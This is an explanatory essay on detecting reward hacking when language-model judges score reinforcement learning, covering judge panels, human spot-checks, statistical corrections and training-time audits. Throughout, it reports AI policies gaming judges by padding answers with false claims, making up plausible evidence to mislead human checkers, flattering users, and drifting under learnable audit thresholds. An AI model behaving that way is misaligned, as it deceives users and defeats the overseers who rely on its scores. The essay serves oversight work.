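A gold reward can score each answer correctly by its own criteria, yet those criteria can leave out something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate this problem from ordinary judging errors. Each prompt in their loops came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions,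 using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b.

The gold reward came from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics but were not used in training. Compared with human graders, the three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100. That is within the range of agreement reported between human graders.

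Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The rate could climb a little without any learned exploit, because random marking errors also create new credits and make up a larger share of them as real improvements run out. But random errors can't fully explain the rise, because the weak judge's reward kept rising steeply after the panel's had levelled off. The rate may also be too low, since a false credit goes uncounted if even one panel member shares the training judge's mistake.

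The strong judge looks less safe when the rubric is removed. The researchers asked the same three panel models to compare answers from the trained and untrained policies, with and without the rubric. On medical questions, the models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, also without the rubric, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

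The rubrics' weighting is a likely cause. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. A policy could therefore score higher by adding claims, and as training went on, its answers grew longer and included more false claims. The evidence for this is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain with different weights.

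A more independent rubric might not have revealed the problem. The weak judge's failure did show up on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, where its policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. But the strong judge's policy kept improving on HealthBench to the end, while the models that judged without a rubric chose the policy's starting point over the trained version. HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to content that should be present. Nobody asked people to compare the two versions, so the judgements without a rubric could be wrong too. Still, the conflict shows that the choice of gold reward can reverse the conclusion.

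The same study proposes a check that needs no outside judge. The policy first answers with the rubric in its prompt. The check then measures how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed, averaged over tokens. A small difference means the policy already answers as if it had seen the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and under the weak judge the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Each run used only one seed. The check could help developers decide when to stop training, but it would not reveal omissions in the rubric because it uses the rubric as its target.

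### Favouritism within a model family

Liu and colleagues used a Qwen judge, an OpenAI gold judge and a Llama policy, so using models from different families did not prevent the problem. In their rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues measured how much family matters when other things are equal. They trained judges from three families (Qwen, Llama and OLMo) on the same preference data and compared how far each judge's scores exceeded the gold reward. For answers from a given family, this excess was about 0.1 standard deviations larger with judges from that family than with judges from other families.

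The premium existed before any optimisation and barely changed when a judge picked the best of up to 256 answers. Under reinforcement learning, the capture index was almost the same whether or not the policy and judge came from the same model family. The estimated difference was 0.002, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.10, so a moderate effect is still possible.

A fixed premium for policies from the gold reward's own model family cancels out when developers track one policy over time, because it raises the first and last scores equally, but it distorts comparisons between policies from different families. If a Qwen-based gold reward scores a Qwen policy 0.1 standard deviations above a Llama policy, the premium alone could account for the gap.

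Wang and colleagues limited the problem by averaging two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. The Qwen-based model rated Qwen answers about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the other did, so averaging halves a small bias. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.925, but both models belong to the same series of reward models and probably learned from similar preference data. Claude Haiku 5.5, which is outside that series, provided a more useful check. It agreed with the gold reward on 87% of the pairs for which it gave a consistent preference, or about 79% of all pairs if undecided ones count as half agreement.

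### Noise in the anchor

Developers check their judges against an *anchor*, a source of quality labels outside the loop. Every gold reward discussed so far can serve as an anchor. Even an unbiased anchor has random errors, which can make judges seem to share a mistake when they don't.

Suppose an anchor happens to score an answer 0.3 too low. Two judges that score it correctly will both appear 0.3 too generous. Over many answers, their apparent errors will rise and fall together because the developer compares both with the same faulty figure. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the exact size of the effect. Leaving aside any constant offset, the judges' apparent errors are e₁ − η and e₂ − η, and

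Cov(e₁ − η, e₂ − η) = Cov(e₁, e₂) + Var(η)

where

- e₁ and e₂ are the judges' true errors on an answer;
- η is the anchor's error, independent of theirs;
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together;
- Var(η) is the variance of the anchor's error.

If the judges' errors are independent and all three variances are 1, the apparent errors have a covariance of 1 and each have a variance of 2. Their correlation is therefore 0.5, although the true correlation is zero.

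The remedy is to compare each judge with a different anchor. With η₁ and η₂ for the two anchors' errors,

Cov(e₁ − η₁, e₂ − η₂) = Cov(e₁, e₂) − Cov(e₁, η₂) − Cov(η₁, e₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the last three terms are zero and only the true covariance remains. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 at every level of anchor noise.

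Real anchors may not be independent. If their errors tend to coincide, the last term is positive and some of the false signal returns. The opposite failure, missing a real shared error, is more dangerous. Suppose both judges and one anchor overrate confident inventions to the same degree. Subtracting that anchor's score removes the shared error from one side of the comparison, so the covariance is zero even though the judges share a serious error. Comparing both judges with the clean anchor alone would overstate the shared error but not conceal it. Developers who have an exact check that measures what they care about don't need a second anchor.

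Comparing the anchors' scores partly tests the assumption. If each score equals true quality plus independent noise, the covariance between two anchors' scores is the variance of true quality, which can't be negative. Afrin and Shihab compared two anchor models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Unless sampling error explains the negative correlation, the two models weren't measuring the same quality with independent errors on the open-ended prompts. A positive correlation would be weaker evidence for the assumption, because shared errors can also produce one.

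Sample size is another obstacle. With 80 pairs of answers to grade-school math problems, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful bound needs roughly 100,000 pairs.

Anchor noise also distorts the capture index, because developers rescale the gold reward by dividing by its spread, which the noise widens. If a judge measures quality perfectly and the gold reward equals quality plus noise with the same variance as quality, the rescaled gold gain is only 0.71 of the judge's gain. The capture index is then 0.29, the same as it would be with an equally noisy judge and a perfect gold reward. Averaging several independent gold readings of each answer reduces this error.

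### Exact checks, stronger judges and people

The table compares possible anchors for a loop with a language-model judge. The risk ratings are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Anchor | Typical mistakes | Risk of sharing the judge's errors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Rejects correct answers in unexpected wording; accepts a reference mentioned in passing | Low | Needs questions with checkable answers |
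| Stronger language model | Overrates formatting, self-praise and plausible excuses | High if it taught the judge or shares its family; otherwise moderate | A rise in its score can mislead |
| Panel from several families | Errors common to current language models | Moderate | Limited by the criteria it applies |
| People | Miss factual errors; tire; differ in taste | Moderate if similar raters labelled the judge's data | Cost |

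Exact checks have the best record at detecting when a judge has been fooled. Su's test for the reference answer was crude. It could miss a correct paraphrase or accept a wrong answer that mentioned the right one, but it did not reward formatting. But an exact check is useless if the policy never passes it. Afrin and Shihab tried a set of programming problems as an anchor, but their small model solved none of them, so every answer got the same score. Exact checks also cover only one part of quality, and many tasks have no single correct answer.

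A stronger judge can still catch failures. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of automatic checkers for mathematics, used GPT-4o to score answers to 1,000 training prompts at each checkpoint. The scores fell steeply towards the end of training, while the policy was exploiting the loop's own checker. Because the test used training prompts, it could detect a fooled checker but not a failure to generalise. A fall in a stronger judge's score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, because a policy has no obvious way to gain from scoring badly with a judge it never trained against. A rise is less convincing evidence of improvement, because the policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b had only eight billion parameters and had never trained against that model directly.

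People can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as a model that has stopped doing what users ask. But someone still needs to check that their judgments are independent of the judge's. If the raters whose comparisons trained the judge could not tell a confident invention from a fact, the judge probably learned to reward inventions, and more raters of the same kind would repeat the mistake. Raters with more time, relevant expertise or reference answers provide a more reliable check. Reading about 100 answers was enough for Liu and colleagues because the policy used its trick consistently, but a rarer fault would require a larger sample.

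## Human spot-checks

A developer who has people spot-check the converged policy's answers must decide how many to sample and how to choose them. Both choices depend on how common the fault is and how often reviewers notice it.

### How many answers to read

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of answers and readers always recognise it. A random sample of n answers misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of finding at least one case requires

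n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Readers need to check 299 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a fault that affects 1% of answers. If they catch only 60% of the faulty answers they read, the detectable rate falls to 0.6% and they need to check 498. A sample of 100 was enough to expose the fooled gold judge in the previous section, but it gives even perfect readers only a 63% chance of finding a 1% fault. The chance falls to 45% if readers catch only 60% of cases.

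If readers find no faulty answers in a sample of n, the 95% upper bound on the rate of faulty answers is close to 3/n, so 300 clean readings put the rate below about 1%. If readers catch only 60% of faulty answers, the bound rises to 3/(0.6 × 300), or 1.7%. For a service that gives a million answers a day, a rate just under that bound would mean nearly 17,000 faulty answers daily. Whether 300 readings are enough depends on how much harm one faulty answer does.

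Measuring how often a fault occurs takes more readings than detecting it. Finding one case in 299 readings is consistent with any rate from about 0.01% to 1.9%. If the true rate is 5%, 300 readings estimate it to within about 2.5 percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many readings.

All of these figures hold only if the answers are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same prompt. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, n answers give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, for example, 300 answers spread over 60 prompts are equivalent to only 100 independent answers. A settled policy often gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, so reading one answer per prompt is usually the best use of a reader's time.

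### Which answers to read

A random sample represents the prompts it came from, and its results need no weighting, but it contains few uncommon prompts. In the rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues wrote separate test questions about studies and laws that do not exist, because their ordinary prompts rarely included a question without an answer. If the pool contains the uncommon prompts, a developer can *stratify* the sample, which means dividing prompts by type, sampling each type separately and weighting the results by how often each type occurs.

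Suppose 10% of prompts concern obscure topics, and the model invents 20% of its answers to those prompts and 0.5% of its answers to all others. The overall rate of invention is then 2.45%. A random sample of 300 answers estimates this rate to within ±1.8 points, but only about 30 of those answers concern obscure topics, so the margin for the obscure-topic rate is ±14 points. Reading 150 answers on obscure topics and 150 on other topics narrows the margin to ±1.2 points for the overall rate and ±6 for the obscure-topic rate. A random sample would need about 640 answers to estimate the overall rate as precisely. With the equal split, the overall estimate must weight each group by its share of prompts, because pooling the 300 answers without weights would suggest a rate of about 10%. If the fault were spread evenly across prompt types, the equal split would estimate the overall rate less precisely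 than a random sample of the same size.

Reading the highest-scoring answers is the quickest way to find out what a judge overrates. In the hypothetical case, inventions make up 5% of the untrained policy's answers and outscore everything else, so the top twentieth consists entirely of inventions. Such a sample estimates the fault rate only among high-scoring answers, but it also gives a rough floor for the overall rate. If 30 of 100 answers from the top tenth are faulty, the overall rate is probably at least 2% to 3%. Finding no faults in the top tenth, however, places no limit on the fault rate among the remaining answers.

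Taking the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt is better than taking the highest-scoring answers overall, because some prompts get high scores whatever the answer. Even then, the design works best on the starting policy and early checkpoints, because once a loop has settled, nearly every answer may have the same high score, and picking from the top is little different from picking at random.

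Developers can combine these designs if they record each answer's chance of selection and divide the fault counts by it. Suppose they have 10,000 answers and read 100 at random from the 1,000 with the highest scores and 90 at random from the other 9,000, so the chances are 0.1 and 0.01. If they find 30 faults in the top group and one in the rest, the estimated total is 30/0.1 + 1/0.01 = 400 faults, or 4%. The single fault from the lower group accounts for a quarter of the estimate because they read so few of those answers.

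### Correcting judge scores with a small human sample

A judge can score thousands of answers for the cost of a few human readings. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the readings to remove the judge's average error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the estimate as

θ = (average judge score on N answers) + (average of s − s̃ on n other answers)

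where s is the human verdict on an answer, s̃ is the judge's verdict on the same answer, and both are 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The estimate is unbiased if the human verdicts are correct and the n answers are a random sample from the same policy on the same prompts. Old readings of an earlier checkpoint will not do.

Suppose a judge approves 90% of 10,000 answers. People and the judge then both grade another 400. The judge approves 352, people approve 296, and both approve 288 of the same answers. The judge's approval rate is therefore too high by (352 − 296)/400, or 14 points, so the corrected estimate is 76%. A refinement combines this estimate with the plain human average of 74%, weighting the two to minimize variance.

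| Method | Estimated share acceptable | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | ±0.6 points |
| 400 human readings alone | 74% | ±4.3 points |
| Judge corrected by the readings | 76% | ±4.0 points |
| Best mixture of the last two | 75% | ±3.8 points |

The judge's estimate has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is wrong by about 14 points. Combining it with the 400 human readings helps only a little, giving about the same precision as 515 human readings alone.

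The saving in human readings depends on the correlation ρ between the human and judge verdicts. With unlimited judge scores, each human reading gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) readings without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor cannot exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, whichever unbiased correction the developer uses. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, they rarely saw savings above a factor of 2, and the exceptions involved the best available models judging much weaker ones.

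A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the policy and the judge each answer two-choice questions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The judge approves an answer whenever it matches its own, which happens on 82% of questions. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.39, so each human reading is worth 1.64 readings made without the judge. If the policy and the judge instead make exactly the same mistakes, the judge approves every answer, and its verdicts add no information to the human readings.

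A loop that has converged on whatever its judge scores highly is close to that second case. The judge will therefore probably reduce the number of human readings needed least for the loops that most need checking, so a developer should plan for as many readings as they would need without it.

The correction is necessary even when the rate of agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the true verdict on 90% of answers can misstate a model's average score by 10 points in either direction. A developer could be sure of ranking two models correctly from such scores alone only if their true averages differed by more than 20 points.

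The ranking can even reverse if the models are better than the judge. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One checkpoint is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and a later one is right on the same 80 and 15 more. The judge marks every extra correct answer as an error, so the score it gives falls from 95 to 85 while the number of correct answers rises from 85 to 95.

### Correcting for readers' mistakes

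Prediction-powered inference takes the human verdicts as the truth. If developers know how often readers err, they can correct for that too:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (c − f)

where c is the share of faulty answers that readers catch and f is the share of sound answers that they flag by mistake. Suppose readers flag 64 of 400 answers, or 16%, and tests on answers of known quality show that c is 60% and f is 5%. The corrected rate is (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 20%. The division also widens the margin, from ±3.6 points to ±6.5, before allowing for any uncertainty in c and f themselves.

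When faults are rare, most flagged answers are false alarms. If 1% of 300 answers are faulty, the same readers will flag about two of the three faulty answers and fifteen sound ones. The correction can then give a negative fault rate, so a careful second reading of each flagged answer is more useful than the correction.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model judges. It builds the judge's rates of correct and false approval into the estimate, and one version lets those rates vary between kinds of output. People's rates can vary too, since readers who spot a factual error in a short answer may miss it in a long one. One option is to use ordinary readers for most of the sample and experts for a small part of it. The mathematics of Dorner and colleagues covers this arrangement, with the ordinary readers as the judge.

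### Whether readers recognise the fault

These calculations all depend on a catch rate, which developers usually measure before training or on another model's answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training changes that rate. They had people check answers from the same model before and after reinforcement learning, then compared those people's verdicts with known correct answers.

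In one task, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Readers earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

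The question-answering model was trained against either a judge built for the task or a general judge fitted to public preference data. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that readers mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, while correctness barely changed. The table shows how often readers approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The last two columns convert these rates into the number of readings needed for a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of answers.

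| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | After | Readings needed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judge | 41.0% | 65.1% | 507 | 857 |
| Questions, general judge | 46.7% | 70.2% | 561 | 1,004 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 425 | 574 |

After the model was trained, readers approved more than 50% of its wrong answers to the two-choice questions, which is worse than chance. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on questions with both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the readers wrote.

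Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check their own models are exposed to the same effect. The team also trained models on true correctness, and wrong answers from those models misled readers far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning on its own.

### The dispute over that experiment

After examining the code and rerunning part of the training, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the loop was badly broken. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the judge never saw the passage. Under these conditions, the policy could not learn to answer correctly and the judge could only reward arguments that sounded right. In the reruns, the trained policy gave the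 same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The code also cut short roughly a third of the programming prompts, a milder version of the same problem.

They then repaired the question-answering loop with the general judge. They gave the policy and the judge the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

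According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the judge's information, since people with little time cannot check a long text either. This reply has some merit, because a passage of 5,000 tokens is far more than most people can read in three minutes. But the published paper presented the loop as standard practice and did not mention that the judge lacked the passage, which the study's human readers did have.

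The rerun covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In their summary, the researchers attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. However, when they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, the policy learned little but the hacking did not return. The change of model or prompting must therefore have played some part, and they did not test which. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

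The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models better at fooling people, but it does less to undermine the experiment's use here. A developer runs a spot-check because the judge may be flawed, and the judge in the original loop was very flawed. People approved more wrong answers from a policy whose judge could not check the facts, and nobody has shown that this measurement was wrong. Many real judges cannot check facts either, although few are as poorly informed as that one. The experiment is reasonable evidence that catch rates can fall in a misaligned loop, but poor evidence of how often or how far they fall in a competently built one.

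A catch rate measured before training may therefore be too high for the settled policy, which would make the problem look rarer than it is. In the earlier example, readers flagged 16% of answers, and a catch rate of 60% implied a true rate of 20%. If the catch rate had fallen to 35%, close to the figure for the task-specific judge after training, the true rate would be 37%.

A clean sample is less reassuring if readers catch a smaller share of the faults in a misaligned loop than in a good one. Suppose 3% of answers are faulty in a misaligned loop and 0.2% in a good one, and readers check 100 answers, starting from a 30% estimate that the loop is misaligned. If they catch 60% of faults in both loops, finding none lowers the estimate to 7%. If they catch only 35% in the misaligned loop, it lowers the estimate to 14%. If readers do find a serious fault and someone verifies it, their general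 accuracy no longer matters.

Developers can remedy this by measuring the catch rate again on the settled policy. They can have it answer questions with known answers, mix its wrong answers into the sample, and count how many the readers flag. The catch rate may still differ on questions that have no answer key. Roughly half the answers were wrong in the study by Wen and colleagues, and readers may be less alert when only one in a hundred is. Giving readers more time and reference material should help, though that study did not vary either.

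### Testers' unease and good metrics

People who spot-check a model's outputs can notice a fault and still fail to stop its release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users found the updated model markedly *sycophantic*. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

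OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed a model update before launch. OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. Staff with long experience of designing model behaviour also talked to the model, in what the company called "vibe checks". The automated evaluations generally looked good and trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing, and no evaluation used for launch decisions measured it. The company released the update based on the trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

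The favourable trial was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward helped weaken the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial counted the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so a policy trained to earn users' immediate approval would tend to do well in it. The testers compared the model with a written specification of how it should behave, which is a more independent standard.

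A tester's unease should not always block a release. The account gives no number of testers or complaints, and it concerns a launch that failed. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, including the good ones, their unease is little evidence of a problem (its likelihood ratio is near 1). Developers can check this by recording testers' verdicts before every launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards. It also helps to turn a vague complaint into a test others can run. In response to a remark that the model feels off, developers could have written fifty prompts in which the user is plainly wrong and counted how often each version agreed with the user.

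OpenAI said it would consider blocking a launch over issues such as deception, reliability and personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let users opt in to an early trial to give direct feedback.

### Audits during training

Spot-checks usually happen after training, but developers can also make them part of the reward. Wang and colleagues tested this in their rent-seeking study by auditing a random share of the policy's answers. An unaudited answer kept the judge's score. An audited answer received

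R = z_g − F · max(0, (z_p − z_g) − τ)

where

- z_p and z_g are the rescaled judge score and gold reward;
- τ is the tolerated gap between them, set so that 90% of the starting policy's answers fell within it;
- F is the size of the fine for exceeding it.

If an answer's judge score is 2.0, its gold reward is 0.5 and τ is 1.0, the excess is 0.5. With F = 5, the answer receives 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.0 instead of 2.0. The study used gold reward models instead of people for all the auditing, so the experiment shows what consistent auditing without fatigue can do, and only suggests what people could do.

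The expected fine was the same in all three random-audit conditions, because the probability of an audit times F was always 1. Since the audits put the gold reward into training, the results are win rates against the starting policy on 300 prompts, judged by the two separate language models mentioned earlier. The approximate audit counts in the table are based on the 307,200 training answers each run produced.

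| Audits | Share audited | F | Answers audited | Win rate against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 0 | 0.666 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 0.672 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 15,400 | 0.709 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 0.714 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 25,200 | 0.731 |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Most of the gain came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Raising the rate to 20% added 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to noise. A rare, enormous fine produces extreme advantages, as low as −28.7 compared with −7.5 under the mild fines, so a few unlucky answers dominate each update.

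Rare, severe audits cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20 but barely improved the win rate. A developer who watched only the index would have thought the audits had worked. The index had become a poor guide because training was now partly optimising it.

The targeted audits checked an answer when the loop's judge scored it well above a second judge from another model family. They reached the highest win rate in the table, with fewer than half as many audits as the frequent mild design. But they were no more efficient than random audits at 5%. Per thousand audits, the random design raised the win rate by 0.0028 and the targeted one by 0.0026. The researchers had set the threshold to catch 5% of the starting policy's answers, but the share grew to 8.2% as the policy changed. Random audits check a fixed share of answers and give the policy no threshold to learn. Under targeted audits, slightly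 more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, an excess of 3.7% compared with 0.1% under random audits, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

Human auditors could not easily replace the gold model. Auditing 5% of one run, for a policy with under two billion parameters, would take them about 510 hours at two minutes an answer. They would also miss some faults, and since those answers would go unpenalised, training could reinforce whatever they tend to miss. The final check should therefore use readers who took no part in the audits and, where possible, questions with known answers.

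## Disagreement among judges

A panel of language-model judges can score every answer at every checkpoint, which would take human readers far too long. If the judges give an answer very different scores, at least one of them must be wrong, so developers can look for problems without labels.

Some developers combine the scores of a panel of judges into the training reward, hoping that a trick that fools one judge will not fool the rest. Others train against a single judge and use the panel as a *monitor*, whose scores never affect training or the choice of checkpoint. The same panel should not do both, because if the reward falls when the judges disagree, the policy will learn to give answers they agree on, and low disagreement will no longer be evidence of quality.

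### Shared and separate errors

Judges use their scales differently, so developers have to calibrate the scores before comparing them, using the rescaling described earlier. Afrin and Shihab define disagreement on an answer y as the variance of the J calibrated scores around their mean:

D(y) = (1/J) · Σ (rⱼ(y) − r̄(y))²

Here rⱼ(y) is judge j's score and r̄(y) is the panel's mean. Scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a mean of 1.0 and a disagreement of 0.02. Scores of 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 have the same mean but a disagreement of 0.5.

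To see which errors D can detect, split each score into three parts:

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where

- q is the answer's true quality;
- c is the error that every judge makes on this answer, its *common-mode error*;
- uⱼ is judge j's own error, independent of c and of the other judges' own errors.

The panel's mean is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the judges' own errors. Averaging shrinks those errors because they partly cancel, but it leaves c unchanged. A judge's distance from the mean is uⱼ − ū, which contains neither q nor c, so disagreement measures only the judges' own errors.

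Suppose each judge's total error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. Then c has variance ρσ², each uⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ², and

error variance of the mean = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J

expected disagreement = (1 − ρ)σ² · (J − 1)/J

The expected squared error of the panel's mean score and the expected variance of the judges' scores around that mean always add up to σ², the average expected squared error of the individual judges. For judges of a given accuracy, more shared error therefore raises the mean's expected squared error and lowers the panel's disagreement by the same amount.

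The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the panel's:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If five judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, their mean score has an error variance of 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. The expected disagreement is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32, and the panel is equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges.

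| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

Adding judges helps little when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of judges is equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones (1/0.6).

Disagreement can also come from harmless differences between prompts. If one judge scores every answer about poetry generously, D rises on those prompts without changing which answer wins. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that reward models are prone to this because training on pairs of answers fixes only the differences between scores. They add a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. If the judges are already trained, developers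 can instead subtract each judge's average score for the prompt. That average should come from a fixed set of older answers, because subtracting the average for current answers would hide a trick that all of them contain.

### What a panel cannot reveal

The scores of a panel cannot separate quality from an error that all its judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by moving the shared error into the definition of quality. Let eⱼ = c + uⱼ be judge j's total error, and let h(y) be any function that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Define

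q′ = q + h and e′ⱼ = eⱼ − h

Then q′ + e′ⱼ = q + eⱼ for every judge, so every score stays the same, and so do the mean, the disagreement and any other statistic computed from the scores. h has to average zero only because a constant would not affect which response wins.

Suppose five judges all score a correct answer 0.7, an invented answer 0.9 and a deflection 0.5. These scores are equally consistent with invented answers really being the best and with their being worth only 0.1 and all five judges overrating them by 0.8. Neither adding a sixth judge with the same bias nor finding a cleverer way to combine the scores would help distinguish the two.

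In general, the covariance between the judges' scores equals the variance of q + c, where q is true quality and c is the error the judges share. Assuming that they share no errors removes the limit, because the covariance then equals the variance of true quality, as it does with independent anchors. But this assumption sets c to zero, which rules out in advance the error that the developer wants to find.

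Comparing the panel's scores with an anchor, such as an exact check or careful human labels, provides evidence of whether the panel overrates. A developer could label 100 inventions and average the difference between the panel's score and the anchor's. If the anchor's errors are independent and have a variance of 1, the standard error of that average is about 0.1, so an overrating of 0.8 would be obvious. Averaging reduces the anchor's random noise but doesn't remove an error that the anchor shares with the judges.

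### How correlated real judges are

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the errors of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four tests, the judges classified relations between short texts, such as whether one statement follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge counted as wrong if it differed from the majority. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two answers.

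On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. The last column of the table comes from a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns. For the three text-relation tests, the simulation also allowed for some items being harder than others.

| Test | Effective judges | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges |
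|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A developer without labels can't tell which judge is best, so the panel may still be a sensible choice. But choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. On MNLI, the correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. A panel with the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. Excluding one method with unstable results, weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted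 for independent judges.

Some of these shared errors may be legitimate differences of interpretation. When people disagree about an item, the majority label may be only one reasonable reading, and judges that choose another will seem to make the same mistake. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli found that the effective number rose only to 2.7, so ambiguity probably explains a small part of the correlation.

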